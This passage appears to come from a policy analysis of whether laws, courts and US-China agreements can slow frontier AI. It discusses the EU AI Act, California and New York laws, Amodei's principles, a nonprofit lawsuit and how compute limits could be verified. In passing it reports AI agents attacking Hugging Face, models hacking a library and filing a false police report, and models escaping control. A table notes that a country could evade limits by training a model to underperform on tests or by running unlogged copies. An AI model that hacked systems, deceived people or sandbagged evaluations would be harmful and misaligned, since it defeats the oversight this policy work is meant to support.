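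An assembly could still work if a legislature promised in advance to vote on the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date and to explain any it rejected. The Cambridge council acted on its residents' report within about a month, but it had authority over every laboratory in the city. A global assembly would need similar promises from several governments, above all the United States and China.

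## Can lawmakers, regulators and courts control the pace?

A citizens' assembly can limit AI only if someone with legal power enforces its decision. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws lets an official halt a training run. Legislators and company leaders have proposed stronger powers, and in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court to stop frontier development.

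### What officials can stop today

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is normally classed this way if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission may know about a large training run while it is under way. It cannot stop the run, however, because the Act largely exempts research before release.

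These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

Once a model is on the market, the Commission can run its own tests and tell the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules generally don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary EU code that also covers models before they reach the market. They promise to continue developing or using a model only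 if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company judges for itself whether they are.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which European law mostly doesn't cover. But California officials cannot block anything under SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The firm in the earlier example gained $1 billion by releasing a dangerous model early, so the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.1% of its gain.

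California had nearly adopted a stronger law. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to weaken it. The amended version resembles California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

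### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state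 laws*, 2026). In July a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

Three years is a long time to bar states from acting, given how quickly AI is changing. Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules, but the California and New York laws are similar enough that differing state rules are not yet a heavy burden for frontier developers.

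Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that states should be free to go further on frontier safety, but would accept federal law overriding state law on more ordinary matters, such as labelling AI-generated content.

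### Testing models like aircraft

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose information. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, and he compared frontier models to aircraft. Airlines cannot fly a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and the FAA can ground it later.

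Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

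The FAA has shown that a regulator can limit an industry's pace directly. In January 2024, after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the agency limited Boeing to making 38 of these aircraft a month. It did not raise the limit until October 2025.

The same aircraft shows how approval can fail. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. An AI regulator that relied on companies to assess their own models would also risk approving systems it did not fully understand.

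AI can endanger the public before it is released, whereas a prototype aircraft on a test flight mainly endangers its crew. A licence required only for release would therefore not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

### Amodei's five principles

Five months later, Amodei asked for powers over training and internal use too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what he wants in a law:

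1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
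5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Parekh describes capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh adds that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Even the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei recommends, which is longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, might delay progress only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

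The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model. If each new model lets them work 20% faster than the one before, they would do as much in 60 days with the old model as in 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set them back only ten days. The delay would be longer if each model were a much greater improvement on the last. Gould and Bostock's figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but their reasoning applies widely. Their 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. To gain that much, lawmakers would have to rely on his fifth principle or on a limit to how much research AI may do.

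Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's argument for speed, thinks the whole approach is inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger could arrive suddenly and nobody can tell how close it is. If evaluators can detect dangerous abilities in time, slowing down to look for them makes more sense than stopping.

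### Permits, shutdown powers and bans

Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders want much stronger controls and are backing the Ban Superintelligence Act. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) explains that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The head of the department would define that term and could change the definition as the technology improved. Companies would have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and buildings, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

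Other proposals are narrower. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models. A company that released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

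The table compares what governments could stop under the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Training run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but companies must report the largest models | Mostly not covered | Yes, through withdrawal orders backed by fines |
| California and New York laws | No | No, but companies must disclose information | No, but companies must disclose information |
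| Amodei, June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Yes, for "advanced" AI | Yes, for "advanced" AI | Yes, for "advanced" AI |

A permit to train a model would resemble nuclear licensing more than aircraft testing, because a power company needs approval before it starts to build a reactor. It would let officials act before a dangerous model existed, but they would have to predict what the model could do. Regulators could be too cautious. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand also contributed.

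In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to withdraw a licence. But two years later, he told Congress that prior approval would be disastrous.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They plan bills that would require independent tests of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Technology shares fell sharply that week, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development.

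None of these plans is close to becoming law. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats also have to agree on how to proceed. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats, one of whom wants a special committee on AI. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named data centres' effect on consumers' energy costs as one of his priorities, but a law on those costs would not necessarily slow AI training.

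Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules and could veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Of the experts Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may cooperate on safety after seeing the results of their inaction. Democrats could also attach AI rules to an annual bill that Congress has to pass, which would make it harder for him to veto them.

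Congressional committees do not need the president's approval to investigate. In October, leading House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI did something its designers did not intend. From January, they will be able to compel executives to testify. Their testimony could reveal evidence that persuades more Republicans to support a law, though it would not slow a company directly.

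### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from directing, on its own, research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

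Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to freeze frontier AI. They are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

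Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the companies themselves. It quotes warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk, and states that "Defendants are not wrong" about the dangers. It also lists recent incidents in which AI models attempted to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

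One of several legal obstacles for the nonprofits is that private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits must still show that these companies' conduct caused such costs.

The nonprofits must also explain why development is unlawful or unfair when no statute forbids building a more capable model. California courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. The companies may argue that SB 53 permits frontier development by regulating it. The nonprofits can reply that a duty to publish a safety plan does not make every training run lawful. Courts distinguish between permitting something and merely not banning it.

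The request for a freeze may be the greatest obstacle. A judge would have to define "more capable", decide how to measure it and supervise five companies for years. California judges can decline cases that would require them to do a regulator's job. The executives' warnings are also mostly about future systems, and their risk estimates are opinions that the companies' lawyers can dispute.

A narrower order would be easier to justify. Breaking into other people's computers is already illegal, so a judge could order a company to keep its hacking tests off the internet without deciding how capable AI should become. Even if the nonprofits lost, they might first obtain internal documents that would help legislators. By November 13, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

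### Acting too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty for regulators, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

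Detailed rules written early can miss what later turns out to matter. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT showed how important those models were. Amodei writes that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. In June 2026 he was still warning against getting ahead of the evidence, but by November he was calling for a power to block training.

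Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A company that pauses a training run unnecessarily loses time and money but can resume it, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This supports giving officials the power to order short pauses before they are certain of the danger. But longer pauses are harder to reverse, because staff leave and foreign rivals catch up.

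Legislators could also let officials adjust the rules as they learn more. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly because, although the American and European laws rely on the amount of computing used in training, a better method could produce the same capability with less. The Ban Superintelligence Act avoids this problem by letting an official redefine "advanced" AI. But companies would not know in advance what they may do, and an official could use the power arbitrarily. American courts might also not allow officials this much freedom. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so Congress would need to describe the agency's powers precisely.

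### Regulators who serve the industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 260 million American adults $10 each and brings five AI companies $520 million each. Few voters would spend a day fighting over $10, but each company could profitably spend hundreds of millions on lobbying. One of Stigler's examples was the American board that regulated airlines, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

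Regulatory capture could slow AI development if established companies won the kind of rules that David Sacks suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting. It could also speed up development if they persuaded officials to approve dangerous models quickly.

Amodei's principles give some support to each side of this argument. They would spare small companies, and a limit on capability would hurt the leaders most because others could catch up. But he also wants tighter controls on the chips and data centres available to Chinese companies, which would help Anthropic commercially as well as serve his stated safety aims. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued, a position that is harder to explain as self-interest.

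Companies can also gain influence when legislators lack technical skills. Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that such legislators may turn companies' voluntary rules into law, even though the companies wrote them with their own goals in mind. If the White House accord became law this way, it would require audits but would not limit the speed of AI development.

Defenders of regulation can point out that capture is not permanent. Congress removed most of the airline board's powers in 1978, although most large airlines objected. Defenders can also cite Tom Wheeler, who had led the lobbying groups for the cable and mobile phone industries before he became head of the Federal Communications Commission. In 2015 he pushed through strict rules on internet providers that both industries opposed.

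Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, wants AI companies to make decisions that serve the public interest. As his title suggests, an imperfect regulator should be compared with companies that regulate themselves. Even an agency partly captured by industry may have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. But it could still do more harm than no agency if its approval made people careless or protected companies from lawsuits.

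### Finding people who understand the models

An agency needs experts who can question what companies tell it. Most American civil servants earn no more than about $200,000 a year, roughly half of what Anthropic offers for some entry-level jobs. Cohen told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

Governments have known ways to hire technical experts. Congress lets some financial regulators pay more than other agencies, and drug companies pay fees that fund the people who review their products. A 0.1% fee on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million, enough to employ 100 specialists at $500,000 each. The fee would have to be compulsory and independent of the agency's decisions, so that a company could not punish the agency for ruling against it. Britain's AI Security Institute has already recruited people who can find faults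 in frontier models.

### When the government wants fewer limits

A government may want fewer limits on the use of AI than a company does. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

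*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two court rulings on the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

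The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not how fast companies may build the next one. But a president who controlled a licensing agency could use its powers in similar disputes. Officials might delay a model because its maker had refused a military contract, or approve a dangerous one because the armed forces wanted it. Amodei proposed in June that the power to block models should cover only the four dangers he listed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

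Supporters of government control can reply that an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how the military operates. If Anthropic could veto a lawful military use of its AI, voters could not remove the people who made that decision. Congress could settle the matter by passing laws that limit autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied its AI.

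The Pentagon also had to defend its actions before judges, one of whom ruled against it. A licensing law could extend this protection to the public by requiring officials to publish their reasons for every decision and letting outside groups challenge approvals in court. If only companies could appeal, judges would never hear about models that officials had wrongly approved.

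## Can any country decide alone?

An American licensing law would not bind companies in China, and opponents of a slowdown treat this as a reason not to pass such a law. When a reporter asked President Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing America's edge a national security threat.

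In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes a longer version of this argument that he often hears. In this version, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. This reasoning assumes that America would lose its lead by slowing down, that China would continue at full speed, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of racing.

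### How large the American lead is

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The Chinese commentator 周 (Zhou, 2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap is narrowing. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, came fourth among 189 models ranked by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Such rankings probably understate the American lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their strongest models from the public.

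China is further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and it has ordered few while it builds up its own industry. Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so he had a reason to stress China's weakness.

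If the lead is 6 to 12 months, a six-week halt at every American company would use up between 12% and 23% of it, even if China lost no time. A year at half speed would use up six months, which is half to all of the lead. Trump's argument is therefore weak against a short delay and much stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Chinese developers may also learn from American models and research. To the extent they do, an American slowdown would slow them too.

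### Whether China would continue at full speed

China's foreign ministry sharply criticized the September calls for a slowdown. The technology site TechRadar, in an article also called *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes Beijing as calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), does not include the Cold War phrase. In that report, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, says that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, and calls for open and inclusive development.

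Guo was responding both to a request to slow down and to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's statement as an answer to that claim. A government that objects to a plan to hold it back might still accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

Two months later, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) expressed much more worry in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone because they spread quickly across borders.

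According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The passage was probably not a slip, because the journal's website repeated the warning on November 27 in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). It is also better evidence of official concern than a press briefing, because *Qiushi*'s writers mainly address party members and have less reason to impress foreigners. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

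The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. 青原 wants each country to choose its own form of regulation, leave room for industry to experiment and set red lines. In 青原's view, countries should build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay blames unnamed countries for destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs. It does not call for slower development, and cooperation on flood warnings would not help prevent an intelligence explosion.

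China's regulations have the same gap. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public, but the rules exempt research and internal use. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training, which the present rules do not.

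Chinese officials have been thinking about loss of control for some time. A government safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

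Chinese companies show little sign of slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, explains that if he delayed his company's training, other companies would develop their models anyway. He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. His reasoning is similar to Trump's with the countries reversed, though one engineer's blog post is not company policy.

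China would therefore probably keep going if the United States slowed down alone. Washington has not tested whether China would also refuse a shared slowdown. Trump told Xi's government in November that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If the race is a stag hunt, in which each side slows only when it trusts the other to do so, then Thompson's third premise is partly self-fulfilling, because each government can point to the other's speed as proof that restraint is pointless.

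### Whether leading makes a country safer

Trump has said that winning would itself help with the risks of AI. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Stronger models can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone download their models' weights, and the United States cannot take those copies back by staying ahead. 周 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one test of reasoning about security flaws, so a country can lead overall and still face a rival that is better at something dangerous.

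Leading in AI also does not protect a country from its own models. The United States was ahead when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A country that leads in AI could use its lead to make time for safety work. If it is a year ahead, it can pause development for six months and still be in front. But pausing means giving up part of the lead, and a government that treats any loss of ground as defeat will not do that.

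People who disagree about whether a country should slow down alone often fear different dangers. Nobody has good estimates of how slowing down would change the risks, but suppose it would cut the chance of losing control of AI by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 points. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a Chinese lead would be less than a tenth as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone may find that easy to accept, but someone who considers it science fiction, or who expects a Chinese lead to end in military defeat, will not.

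### What an agreement would need

The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon hopes that Chinese developers will reach the same conclusions he did, and told ABC that some form of "mutual slowing" should be easy. Even if both governments wanted it, they would have to limit something that inspectors could measure.

| What to limit | How to check | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in a training run | Data centre records, with inspectors repeating samples of the work | Find methods that get more capability from the same computing |
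| Number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, and visits to data centres | Build or buy chips in secret |
| Capability of models | Common tests by outside evaluators | Hide the best model, or train it to do badly on the tests |
| How soon a model may help build its successor | Logs of internal use | Run a copy somewhere else |

Computing is the easiest of these to count. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Satellites can spot a data centre that large, but many ordinary ones are as big, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The limit would also have to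 fall over time. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, 3,600 chips could do the same job after three years.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep the data and settings it had used. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see if they got the same result. If 1% of the parts broke the rules, checking 300 of them would find at least one violation about 95% of the time. The method covers only chips that inspectors know about. Today a few companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which makes the chips easier to trace. But American export controls give China a reason to make its own, which would be harder for outsiders to count.

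Rival countries have let each other's inspectors in under arms control treaties. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They watched the gates and could examine shipments large enough to hold a banned missile, without learning how the factory worked. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. For inspectors, AI is closer to biology than to missiles, because a harmless project and a dangerous one can use the same equipment, and stolen model weights fit on a few disks.

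An agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Neither the United States nor China can fine the other, so the main penalty would be that the injured side resumed its own work, perhaps with trade restrictions as well. That deters cheating only if inspectors discover it early. Suppose both countries have stopped with one six months ahead, and the one behind secretly resumes. If inspectors take three months to notice, it closes half the gap at its normal speed, or all of it if AI assistance has doubled that speed. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make an agreement more valuable but harder to enforce, which is a good reason to negotiate one now, while inspectors still have months to detect cheating.

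### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an agreement to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to both governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the visit as producing few breakthroughs.

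The hotline could still prevent a serious mistake. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But a call only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Thorbecke also wants direct channels between companies and researchers, who would know the details of an incident before any official did.

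When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that the two would "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about nuclear weapons. The Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail. None of these promises limits AI development or includes a way to check that either side is keeping them.

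### Countries with no frontier company

Most of the world has no part in these talks. 青原 cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry, while most developing countries are left to adapt to rules that others write. Those countries are still exposed to AI's risks. The essay describes AI-assisted attacks in 2026 on water and electricity systems in several cities around the world, originating in more than one country.

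These countries can take part in international discussions of AI through the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy, and an annual dialogue open to every member state. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. 张 (Zhang, 2026) reports in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* that the panel has since warned of enormous risks from rapid, uncontrolled deployment, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance at the first dialogue, in Geneva in July. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the power to inspect data centres or order anyone to stop developing AI.

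China offers to speak for developing countries and initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. Its case has merit because free Chinese models, which are cheap to run, have given poorer countries AI they could not otherwise afford. But China also hosts frontier companies that gain when those models spread. Poorer countries may not want what either power wants. Many would lose more than rich countries if better medicine and schooling were delayed, but they also have less money to repair the damage after an accident.

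A few countries without a leading AI company have considerable power over the pace of AI development. Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. The Netherlands has already restricted ASML's sales to China, though partly under American pressure, so a small country's power can serve a larger ally. The European Union can close a big market to unsafe models. Countries that offer cheap electricity for data centres have less power, because companies can build elsewhere. According to 周, OpenAI suspended a large project in north-east England in April 2026 over energy costs and slow connections to the grid.

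Countries with none of these advantages have influence mainly through their votes, which have little effect if powerful countries don't take part. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has such weapons has joined it. The global citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would face the same problem.

A more modest demand might succeed. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges a country to promptly tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The convention did not require anyone to close a reactor, which helps explain how quickly they agreed. A similar convention for AI would extend the warnings of the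 American and Chinese hotline to every country at risk. Kenya or Peru would then learn from the United States or China that an escaped model might be in its networks, without waiting for a company to publish a report.
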